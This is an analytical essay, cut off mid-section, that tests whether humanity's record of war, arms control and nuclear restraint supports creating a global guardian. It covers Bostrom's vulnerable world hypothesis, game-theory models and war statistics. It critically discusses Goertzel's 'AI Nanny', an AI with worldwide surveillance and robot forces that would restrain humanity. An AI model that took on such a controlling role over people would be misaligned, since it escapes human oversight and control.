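# Does Humanity's Record of War and Failed Cooperation Show That It Needs a Global Guardian?

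## The argument that humanity cannot be trusted to coordinate

To avoid the damage from war, arms races and cross-border pollution, separate governments have to hold back, and no authority above them can make them do so. Some writers on catastrophic risk conclude that if humanity cannot reliably restrain itself, something else should be able to restrain it. They have in mind a global guardian, an authority above states that could stop any state or group from committing acts that could devastate civilisation. The guardian might be a world government, a single dominant power or, in recent versions, an advanced AI.

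The idea appears in the literature on AI policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would keep the world stable. It adds that, after a successful American national project to build advanced AI, people could leave that question to future superintelligent systems.

No single writer sets the argument out in exactly the following steps, but most versions need all of them.

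1. Continued technological development will put the devastation of civilisation within reach of some states or groups.
2. Humans, organised as separate states, cannot reliably coordinate to prevent that devastation. (*This is the incapacity premise, the one under test.*)
3. A global guardian could reliably prevent it.
4. Creating a guardian carries less risk than going without one.
5. Therefore humanity should create a guardian.

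If the incapacity premise is false, treaties, deterrence and ordinary diplomacy can do the guardian's work, and nobody needs to take the risk of creating one. The premise depends on what "reliably" means. Hardly anyone disputes that states sometimes cooperate and sometimes fail to. The argument needs the stronger claim that, on matters that could devastate civilisation, states fail often enough to make continued reliance on them reckless.

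The claim that humanity cannot be trusted to coordinate is partly a reading of history and partly a forecast, and most of the disagreement may be about the forecast. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk, about 40 per cent concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent facts and 11 per cent values. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, but one of the factual disputes was close to this one. It concerned whether the past pattern, in which people found countermeasures to each dangerous technology, extends to risks that allow no recovery.

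Writers who argue that humanity cannot be trusted to coordinate often cite the past in a single sentence. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, would welcome a collective decision to postpone highly capable machines until their makers could guarantee safety, but thinks the "historical track record" is a reason not to count on one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the argument more carefully, accepting that some arms control succeeded but claiming that governing AI requires coordination "qualitatively beyond what successful arms control achieved".

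### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest statement of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

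Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, physicists could not have kept the secret for long, governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal, and somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

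His vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the point. Under this hypothesis, continued technological development will at some stage produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than 7.5 per cent of the world's population.

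The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone opposes.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
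- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The item on global governance in Bostrom's definition is the premise that humanity cannot reliably coordinate. He mostly takes it as a description of the present order and asks what technology might do to such a world. In his account, the world could leave this condition through strong global governance, which could rest on one dominant power or on "powerful multilateral institutions". Treaties that worked reliably enough would therefore qualify, without a guardian in the sense of a separate ruler.

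Bostrom sorts possible vulnerabilities into four types. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that it could be caused by the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves. His hypothetical nuclear bomb made of glass and metal is an example.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, especially on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so neither had much to gain from striking first. He imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The side that struck first would then be left relatively unscathed and the other would not survive, so fear alone could push both towards a war that neither wanted.

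A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it actually is, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He guesses that half the world might take a harmful action even if it saved each person less than 1 per cent of annual income.

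Type-0 vulnerabilities are accidents. A physics experiment might unexpectedly set off a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet, though Bostrom cites analyses that found the chance of this completely negligible. He reserves the Type-0 label for cases in which the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well, so the incapacity premise has no bearing on them. Easy nuclear weapons are mainly a problem of policing, although a single state that refused to police its own territory would endanger everyone else. The premise matters most for the first strike and for global warming, where governments themselves have reasons to take the harmful action.

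Bostrom offers little history in support. He writes that states have often failed at easier problems than a safe first strike, and that "human history is covered head to foot with the pockmarks of war". His longest example is nuclear disarmament. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that annihilation was a real possibility. They could have cut the risk substantially by giving up all or most of their weapons, which could also have saved humanity more than ten trillion dollars. Instead, the world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and decades of effort have produced only limited disarmament. He adds in a note that the world's efforts on global warming "do not inspire confidence".

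The record of wars is weak evidence for the premise because it doesn't show how often states in dispute avoided war. The disarmament case is weak for a different reason. Governments failed to remove the danger, but the catastrophe has not happened, and which fact matters more depends on whether restraint or luck explains the outcome.

Bostrom himself concedes that international treaties and anti-proliferation efforts deserve part of the credit for there being only nine nuclear-armed states. In his note on global warming, he adds that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He declines to judge whether stronger global governance would be desirable overall, since a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress.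 His further argument, that a new danger could leave too little time for negotiation, does not depend on states being bad at cooperating.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed a guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. Its programming would forbid it to rewrite its own goals, and would strongly inhibit it from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The Nanny is meant to give people time to work out how to make the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence runs far beyond the human level, go well. In the journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny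 to delay the singularity* (2012), Goertzel also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

He rests the case on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, humans will increasingly lack the capability to monitor its development worldwide and to forestall radically dangerous events.
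4. An AI Nanny is a much easier technical problem than a technology that would predictably launch a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the last of these normative and the others empirical, and he describes the empirical ones as likely but uncertain. His claim about monitoring and forestalling restates the incapacity premise. Bostrom attributes the problem to incentives, since states could cooperate but each has reasons to defect. Goertzel puts more weight on competence, and complains that regulatory agencies are too slow and unsophisticated to keep up. He also argues from incentives, writing that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

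Goertzel's version is harder to test against the past because it concerns a trend. Humans could have coped until now and still be losing the ability to cope. He accepts this when he compares the Nanny to government, which he says Stone Age people did not need because they were few and had no very dangerous technologies. He cites "recent social and technological trends" but examines no case in which states tried to restrain a technology.

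His reply to the objection that a Nanny would require a world government also contains a tension. He says that either one party would have to install it without asking permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now, and he expects such cooperation to come much more easily once leaders grasp the risks. If he is right, the same cooperation might control the dangerous technologies directly. The premise about technical ease is also disputed. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a safe Nanny requires solving most of the problems of a fully friendly AI.

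### A game with ten countries

Bostrom's incentive argument relies on the idea of a collective action problem, where each party gains by not cooperating even though all would be better off if all cooperated. A small game with invented numbers shows how this works.

Ten countries share an atmosphere. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 4 to itself, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone pays 4 and gets 1 back, a loss of 3. If all ten cut, each pays 4 and receives 10, a gain of 6. But whatever the others do, each country is better off by 3 if it doesn't cut.

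| Other countries that cut | Its payoff if it cuts | Its payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |

In every row, the country is better off by 3 if it does not cut. It can refuse without being wicked or badly informed. A promise from the other nine to cut does not help, because the country still gains 3 by refusing. Benefiting from others' effort without contributing is called free-riding. If all ten countries reason this way, nobody cuts and each ends with 0, when each could have had 6 if all had cut.

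An agreement runs into the same incentive. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, points out that no country can be forced to join such an agreement and that members can withdraw, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying than by leaving. Suppose members cut only while cutting benefits them as a group. Five members each get 5 and pay 4, a gain of 1. If one leaves, the remaining four would only break even, so they stop cutting and the country that left falls back to 0. Each of the five therefore stays. With six members, a country does better by leaving, because the other five keep cutting and it gets 5 instead of 2. The agreement settles at five members, who gain 1 each while the five outsiders gain 5 each, and the world gets 30 of the 60 available.

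Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. But what counts as small depends on the problem, so three countries may be too many in one case and 200 may be few enough in another. The theory therefore does not support the general claim that states cannot cooperate.

Different payoffs can also remove the dilemma. Suppose that a catastrophe will occur unless all ten countries cut, and that it would reduce each country's payoff by 20. A country that expects the other nine to cut now gets 6 by joining them and −11 by refusing, so it joins. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes this as a coordination game, in which some actors benefit from cooperating if enough others do. The same article reports a finding by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg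 that uncertainty about where the threshold lies brings the dilemma back. In the original game, a fine of more than 3 on every country that does not cut would also remove the dilemma, because cutting would then be the better choice whatever the others did. A guardian could impose the fine, but so could a powerful state or a group of trading partners.

### Four questions for the record

How closely real states resemble the ten countries is an empirical question. Bostrom mentions war, nuclear weapons, climate and ozone. Adding arms control, the treaty banning biological weapons and the response to COVID-19 makes seven cases, and the same four questions apply to each.

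1. What restraint did the case require, and what would a state have gained by breaking it? Giving up a weapon that no general wants is weak evidence of an ability to cooperate.
2. What did states achieve, measured against what the danger required and not only against what they promised?
3. What produced the result: self-interest, an agreement, pressure from a strong state, or luck? Only some of these give grounds for expecting the result to last.
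4. How near did it come to failing? A near miss, an event that could have led to catastrophe and that judgement, safeguards or chance stopped late, leaves the same clean outcome behind it as a danger that was never close.

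## War between states since 1945

War is the oldest criticism of states and the one with the longest record of data. The great powers have not fought an all-out war with one another since 1945. Researchers disagree about whether states have become better at avoiding war or have just been lucky, and much of the disagreement is about which wars to count and how to treat the very largest ones.

### Counting wars

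Most work on long-run trends uses the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars between states since 1816. It includes a war only if at least 1,000 people died in battle. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, at Uppsala University in Sweden, has data from 1946 onward. It counts a "state-based" conflict when armed force between two parties, at least one of them a government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a year, and it calls the conflict a war if deaths reach 1,000 in a calendar year. Most state-based conflicts are civil conflicts, and only a small share are between states.

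The newest figures, published in June 2026, cover 2025. *UCDP* (Uppsala University, 2026) recorded 65 state-based conflicts, the most in any year since 1946, and 13 wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report based on the same data, breaks the deaths down by type.

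| Organised violence in 2025 | Deaths (approximate) |
|---|---|
| State-based conflicts, both interstate and civil | 153,000 |
| One-sided violence against civilians | 76,500 |
| Conflicts between non-state groups, such as drug cartels | 14,500 |
| All three (Uppsala's total) | 244,600 |

Non-state forces in Sudan did most of the one-sided killing, so those deaths have little bearing on whether states can restrain one another. The war between Russia and Ukraine is more relevant. It killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths. Rustad adds that there were more battle deaths in the past five years than in the twenty years before them.

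The record count of eight needs careful reading because a border clash that kills 30 soldiers counts as much as the war in Ukraine. Uppsala's list includes Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Syria. PRIO also names Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia. Several of these conflicts would probably fall below the Correlates of War threshold.

### The case for a decline

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the phrase "the long peace" in 1986. As Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel recount in *After the Hemoclysm*, he meant that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided unlimited war for forty years despite provocations that might have set one off in an earlier period, not that war had stopped. The psychologist Steven Pinker claimed much more broadly in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that every form of violence he managed to measure had declined. Others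 found that battle deaths as a share of world population had fallen since the Second World War.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest often eliminated states before 1945 but has almost never done so since, a change she credits to a norm against conquest. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *The Internationalists* (2017), trace the decline in conquest to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. They argue that other states eventually stopped recognising conquered territory as the conqueror's property, which removed much of the reason to conquer it.

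The political scientist Dan Altman qualified this in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020). He found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier work had recognised. Governments now more often seize a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war over it. This suggests that states have become more careful about the risk of war, which is an achievement, but have not given up taking land by force.

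### How much a quiet spell can prove

If wars on the scale of the world wars start at random, with the same probability every year (a Poisson process), the chance of going *T* years without one is e^(−T/m), where *m* is the average number of years between them. With an average gap of 100 years, the chance of having none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is e^(−0.81), or about 44 per cent.

| Average gap between such wars | Chance of 81 years without one |
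|---|---|
| 25 years | 4% |
| 50 years | 20% |
| 100 years | 44% |
| 200 years | 67% |

The absence of such wars since 1945 is therefore good evidence against a rate of one every 25 years, but weak evidence against a rate of one a century. Someone who first thought it equally likely that the rate was still one a century or had fallen to one every 500 years should, after 81 years without such a war, put the probability of the lower rate at about 66 per cent, a modest increase. If the rate were still one a century, about 300 years would have to pass without one before the chance of so long a gap fell below 5 per cent, the usual standard in statistics.

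Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analyzed 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare, very large events. They found that the distribution of casualties was "fat-tailed", which means that a few enormous events dominate the total. The tail was so fat that the average size of a war at first looked infinite. Since no war can kill more people than exist, they adjusted for that limit and estimated that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average of the wars on record. If they are right, averaging past wars understates the danger.

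They also found that conflicts with at least 5 million dead came 93 years apart on average, and that the gaps typically differed from that average by more than 110 years. They could therefore infer very little from sixty years without such a conflict. For the period after 1500, which has better sources, they found no trend in the number of large conflicts.

The choice of measure affects this result a good deal. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled past casualties up to today's population, the average gap between conflicts of that size fell to about 35 years. The simple Poisson formula then gives sixty years without one a chance of about 18 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the unscaled figure. In their 2015 paper they write that the data count neither for nor against a structural change, but in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) Taleb makes the stronger claim that the risk of violent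 conflict "has not been decreasing". Failing to detect a decline doesn't establish that there was none, particularly with so few very large wars in the data.

### Clauset's simulations

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset looked only at wars between states. He used the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists from 1823 to 2003 to test a model that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, had proposed in the 1940s. In the model, wars start at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a power law, with the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths proportional to x^(−α). *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) gives the same analysis in more detail.

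Both parts of the model fit the data. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and for wars above 7,061 deaths Clauset estimated the power-law exponent, α, at 1.53. With that value, about 30 per cent of the wars that reach a given size also reach ten times that size. If American heights followed such a power law with the same average as now, Clauset calculates, 180 million people would be about 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past all these people in a line would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out.

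Clauset then tested the long peace against the model. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by size, meaning at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He kept the actual starting years of the 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. A spell like the long peace would therefore be normal even if nothing had changed. To find out how long the peace would have to last to be convincing evidence of a change, he extended the simulations beyond 2003, assuming that the post-war pattern would continue. The pattern took another 100 years to become statistically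 significant at the 5 per cent level, and even a complete absence of large wars would have shortened this by only a few decades. He later told Nautilus that a model with information about who fights whom, and why, might shorten the wait.

The 62 per cent figure is the chance that such a quiet spell would turn up anywhere in 180 years. There were independent reasons to think that something had changed around 1945, including nuclear weapons and the United Nations, so it seems fair to examine that period specifically. At the pre-1940 rate of one large war every 6.2 years, the next 64 years should have brought about ten. A Poisson calculation puts the chance of five or fewer at roughly 5 or 6 per cent. This calculation treats the earlier rate as exactly known, which makes the result look firmer than it is. Still, it suggests that Clauset's data give less support to the view that nothing has changed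 than the 62 per cent figure implies. Clauset himself concludes that a change may have occurred, but not a dramatic one.

Clauset also estimated that a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War has about a 43 per cent chance of occurring over a century, if the process that produces wars has not changed.

### Braumoeller on how wars start and spread

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), distinguished how often states start fighting from how far the fighting escalates, since "decline of war" can refer to either. According to a passage that Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. On this account, Pinker's more optimistic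 picture relied heavily on Europe.

He found no decline in the tendency of wars to escalate. He fitted power laws to the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that the slope was the same. *Trends in International Warfare*, his project's page, concludes that extremely lethal wars are no less likely now than in the 1930s. He told the Mershon Center at Ohio State University that the process of escalation behind the two world wars was still there. He attributed apparent declines to luck. But his own figures for the years after the Cold War suggest that luck is not the whole explanation, and his project also concludes that patterns of international order strongly influence how often conflicts start. If so, governments can affect how many wars start, even if they have not yet learned to limit their size.

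### The replies

Some replies use the same kind of data with different statistics. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for a change-point, the date when the distribution of battle deaths most plausibly shifted, in the 95 Correlates of War conflicts up to 2007, using wars of every size as well as the extreme ones. They found 1950, the year the Korean War began, to be the most likely date. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the periods clearly differ. Fagan, Knight, MacKay and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also identified 1950, along with 1910 and some less certain dates.

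Spagat and colleagues object to the Correlates of War data. For the nineteenth century, the list includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, a period that includes the scramble for Africa. Leaving out colonial wars makes the nineteenth century look peaceful and any later decline harder to see. Spagat and colleagues prefer a newer database, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths and doesn't require the belligerents to be states.

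From 1800 to 1950 these wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but the database lists 49. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few would be below 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, about 40 would be expected and 28 occurred, and the probability of so few is about 3 per cent.

Spagat and colleagues find no good evidence of a slowdown among the largest quarter of wars, and they argue that the sample is so small that their test could hardly detect one. That is a fair defence, but the database they use has ten wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths between 1800 and 1950 and four between 1951 and 2011, which is about one every 15 years in both periods.

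Two other disputes, over medicine and population growth, affect how to read these numbers. Fazal has argued that battle deaths exaggerate the decline because better military medicine turns deaths into injuries. Spagat and colleagues accept that the effect is real, at least for rich countries, but point out that battle deaths also exclude soldiers' deaths from disease, which used to be much more common. Clauset objects that dividing by world population produces an apparent decline almost automatically, because population has grown so much. Spagat and colleagues think both the raw and the adjusted measures are useful, as they are for homicide, and their evidence for decline is much stronger on the adjusted one. The share of people killed seems more relevant to the survival of civilisation, and Bostrom's threshold is a share, 15 per cent of the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb estimate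 that China's Three Kingdoms wars killed 19 per cent, which would pass that threshold, though those wars lasted for decades and ancient Chinese population figures are unreliable.

The number of conventional wars has probably declined since 1950. This is partly due to the end of colonial conquest, which stopped partly because there was little left to conquer and later because the empires broke up. Nobody has established whether the chance of a very large war has declined.

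### Ukraine and the fighting of 2025 and 2026

Neither Clauset's data nor Project Mars extends to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Deaths in that war in 2025 alone were more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. But large wars also occurred during the long peace, at a rate of one every 12.8 years. At that rate, the 22 years from 2004 to 2025 should have included one or two, and Ukraine is the one obvious case between states. Spagat and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that a single war could not reverse their result, but they allowed that the war in Ukraine might mark a change for the worse.

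The invasion is stronger evidence against the claim about conquest. Russia tried to take Ukraine's capital and then declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions. This is the large, openly violent kind of conquest that had become rare. The norm against conquest did not deter the attempt, but it still affects what a conqueror can gain, since most governments refused to recognise the annexation.

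The smaller conflicts of 2025 may be the more worrying sign. Rustad notes that several dormant border disputes turned violent, and that escalation in the Middle East continued in 2026 with a war between the United States and Iran. If Braumoeller is right that escalation has not become less likely, each new conflict adds to the chance of a very large war. In Clauset's model, roughly one interstate war in 80 grows to the size of the Second World War. Most of the eight conflicts of 2025 were probably too small to count as wars in his data, so that rate cannot be applied to them directly, but a lasting increase in the number of wars would raise the risk in proportion.

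### Why the great powers have not fought

One theory holds that trade prevents war because states that depend on each other's goods would lose too much by fighting. The European powers traded heavily before 1914 and fought anyway. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examines an earlier statistical model of armed disputes between pairs of states, using war as the outcome instead, and reports null findings. Wars are so rare that these findings prove little, but they don't support the theory either.

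**Democracy.** Democracies have very seldom fought wars against each other, and most of western Europe has been democratic since 1945. This helps to explain why France and Germany stopped fighting. It cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other, which mattered most for preventing catastrophe.

A norm against conquest would apply to all states, and it fits the fact that conquest has almost stopped eliminating states since 1945. Its effect is hard to separate from that of American power, because the United States, the strongest state in this period, also had an interest in keeping borders where they were.

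Fear of nuclear retaliation is the obvious explanation for superpower restraint, and it fits the timing. But it explains little about the many pairs of states without nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and still fought in 2025.

Spagat and colleagues emphasise the lessons of the Korean War. First the North and then the American-led forces tried to take over the other half of the country, and both attempts ended in disaster. Citing the political scientist Robert Jervis, they argue that American planners had hardly considered the idea of a limited war before Korea. Afterwards the superpowers competed through arms races and proxy wars and mostly left each other's core territory alone. Clauset raises the possibility that peace among the mainly European powers coincided with more conflict in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, and that the two are connected.

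### The four questions

States showed substantial restraint after 1945. They had often gained land by war before then, and a government that attacked a weaker neighbour could still hope to do so. But modern war also became unlikely to benefit many attackers, as the Korean War showed, and in those cases staying at peace took little cooperation.

States have nearly ended the conquest of whole countries and have probably greatly reduced the number of conventional wars. This is less impressive as protection, because most of the danger lies in a single enormous war. Even if states had halved the rate of wars on the scale of the Second World War, which no one has shown, the chance of one in the next century would fall from Clauset's 43 per cent to about 25 per cent. Few people would call that reliable protection. However, the 43 per cent figure comes from a model that assumes nothing has changed,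 so it cannot prove that states have failed to reduce the risk.

Researchers have not been able to separate the causes of the relative peace between states since 1945. Self-interest, norms and fear of nuclear retaliation all probably contributed, and luck could account for much of the absence of very large wars. Some causes can also reverse, as when democracies become autocracies or alliances break up.

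The peace between the great powers came closest to failing in Korea, where Chinese and American troops fought each other directly. Spagat and colleagues cite the historian Rosemary Foot's finding that the war came perilously close to becoming nuclear. It stayed limited because of choices leaders made after the fighting had begun, when they had little experience of limiting a war.

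## Nuclear weapons unused since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Nuclear-armed states have lost wars without using nuclear weapons. Warning systems have also falsely reported attacks, and nobody fired in response.

Researchers have explained the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 by deterrence (fear of retaliation), a taboo (a shared belief that using them is wrong, whatever the military situation) and luck (events nobody planned). All three explanations could be partly true, but we would expect different historical evidence for each. If only deterrence mattered, states would have held back against opponents that could retaliate and used the bomb against some that could not. If a taboo mattered, they would also have held back against opponents that could not retaliate, and leaders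 would have worried in private about the moral and political consequences. If luck mattered a great deal, the archives would contain cases in which an accident of timing or personality prevented a launch.

### Deterrence and the second strike

A nuclear power deters an attack when a potential attacker expects to lose more from retaliation than it could gain by attacking. This requires a secure second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still do unacceptable damage. Bostrom's "safe first strike" describes a situation in which neither side has such a force.

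1. Two countries keep all their nuclear weapons at a few air bases. Suffering a full surprise attack costs a country 100. Striking first destroys most of the enemy's bombers, so the retaliation costs only 10.
2. During a crisis, a leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting has an expected cost of 20 and striking first costs 10, so the leader strikes, even though peace would have been better for both countries.
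3. The enemy's leader can do the same sum, which makes an attack more likely from both sides.
4. Each country now puts missiles on submarines that the other can't find. Striking first no longer disarms the enemy, and the retaliation costs 95. Waiting is now better unless the leader is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming.

A secure force also makes false alarms less dangerous, because a leader who trusts it can wait to see whether any warheads land. The superpowers gave up part of this advantage by also keeping many missiles on land, where an attack could destroy them. They therefore wanted the option of launching those missiles within minutes of a warning.

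Deterrence fits the behaviour of the superpowers from about the late 1950s, when the United States became vulnerable to Soviet retaliation. *When the world's at stake*, a commentary on nuclear policy in War on the Rocks, attributes restraint in the Cuban missile crisis mainly to mutual vulnerability and much less to morality. *The Nuclear Taboo*, by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), accepts deterrence as an explanation for the superpowers but lists cases it does not cover. For about ten years the United States had a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage, yet it did not use the bomb in Korea. Nor did the United States use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, Britain in the Falklands, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Nuclear weapons also failed to deter several non-nuclear states. China attacked American forces in Korea, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982,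 and Iraq fired on Israel and on American forces in 1991.

Writing in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist John Mueller (2018) doubts that deterrence was needed. He argues that the Soviet Union never seriously considered attacking western Europe, and that the Second World War had already taught both sides to avoid another great-power war. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that all Warsaw Pact plans assumed that NATO would start the war. If Mueller is right, the superpowers avoided nuclear war mainly because neither wanted any war with the other. They could still have gone to war by mistake, and planners who expect the other side to attack first seem especially likely to misread an exercise or a radar signal.

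### Leaders who considered using the bomb

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, which she distinguishes from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. She argues that this record cannot be explained without the taboo, but she does not claim that the taboo explains most of it. Her evidence comes largely from what American officials said to one another.

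During the Korean War, President Truman's military chiefs gave practical reasons against using the bomb. The stockpile was small, they saw few good targets, and a disappointing result would weaken deterrence in Europe. State Department officials worried more about world opinion, especially if the bomb were used against Asians a second time. When Truman let slip at a press conference in November 1950 that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Truman later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. But in April 1951 his commander in Korea received authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

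President Eisenhower had few such doubts. The stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 by 1953, and his National Security Council discussed using them in Korea seven times that spring. He agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed", though Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out their use for the time being. But in May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, if the peace talks collapsed. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concedes that this decision partly explains why the weapons were not used in Korea, and that the taboo mostly bought time. Of all the times leaders considered using nuclear weapons deliberately, this one may best support the view that luck prevented it, though a contingency plan is still some way from an order.

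Vietnam is a harder test, because the United States lost the war. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, later wrote that Vietnam had plenty of suitable targets and that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, which contradicted official policy. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops were besieging American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington closed it down for fear of a leak.

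President Nixon had no comparable scruples. In 1969 his staff drew up Operation Duck Hook, a massive escalation that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests. If Tannenwald reads him correctly, other people's belief in the taboo restrained him even though he did not share it.

A sceptic of the taboo can attribute much of this to prudence. American officials feared that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would bring China into the war, and Mueller thinks conventional weapons can destroy almost any target just as well. Tannenwald replies that the practical objections were not independent of the moral ones. In Korea, officers who opposed using the bomb tended to say there were no good targets, while those who favoured it tended to find plenty. The army was also unprepared for nuclear war on the battlefield, partly because Truman had shown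 little interest in preparing it. Tannenwald's argument seems right, but it also means that nobody can measure how much the taboo contributed.

Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) traces the taboo against using nuclear weapons to protest movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons, which built it up despite long-standing resistance from the American government. No general legal ban supports the taboo. In 1996 the World Court found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but could not decide whether it would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

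### Would the public object?

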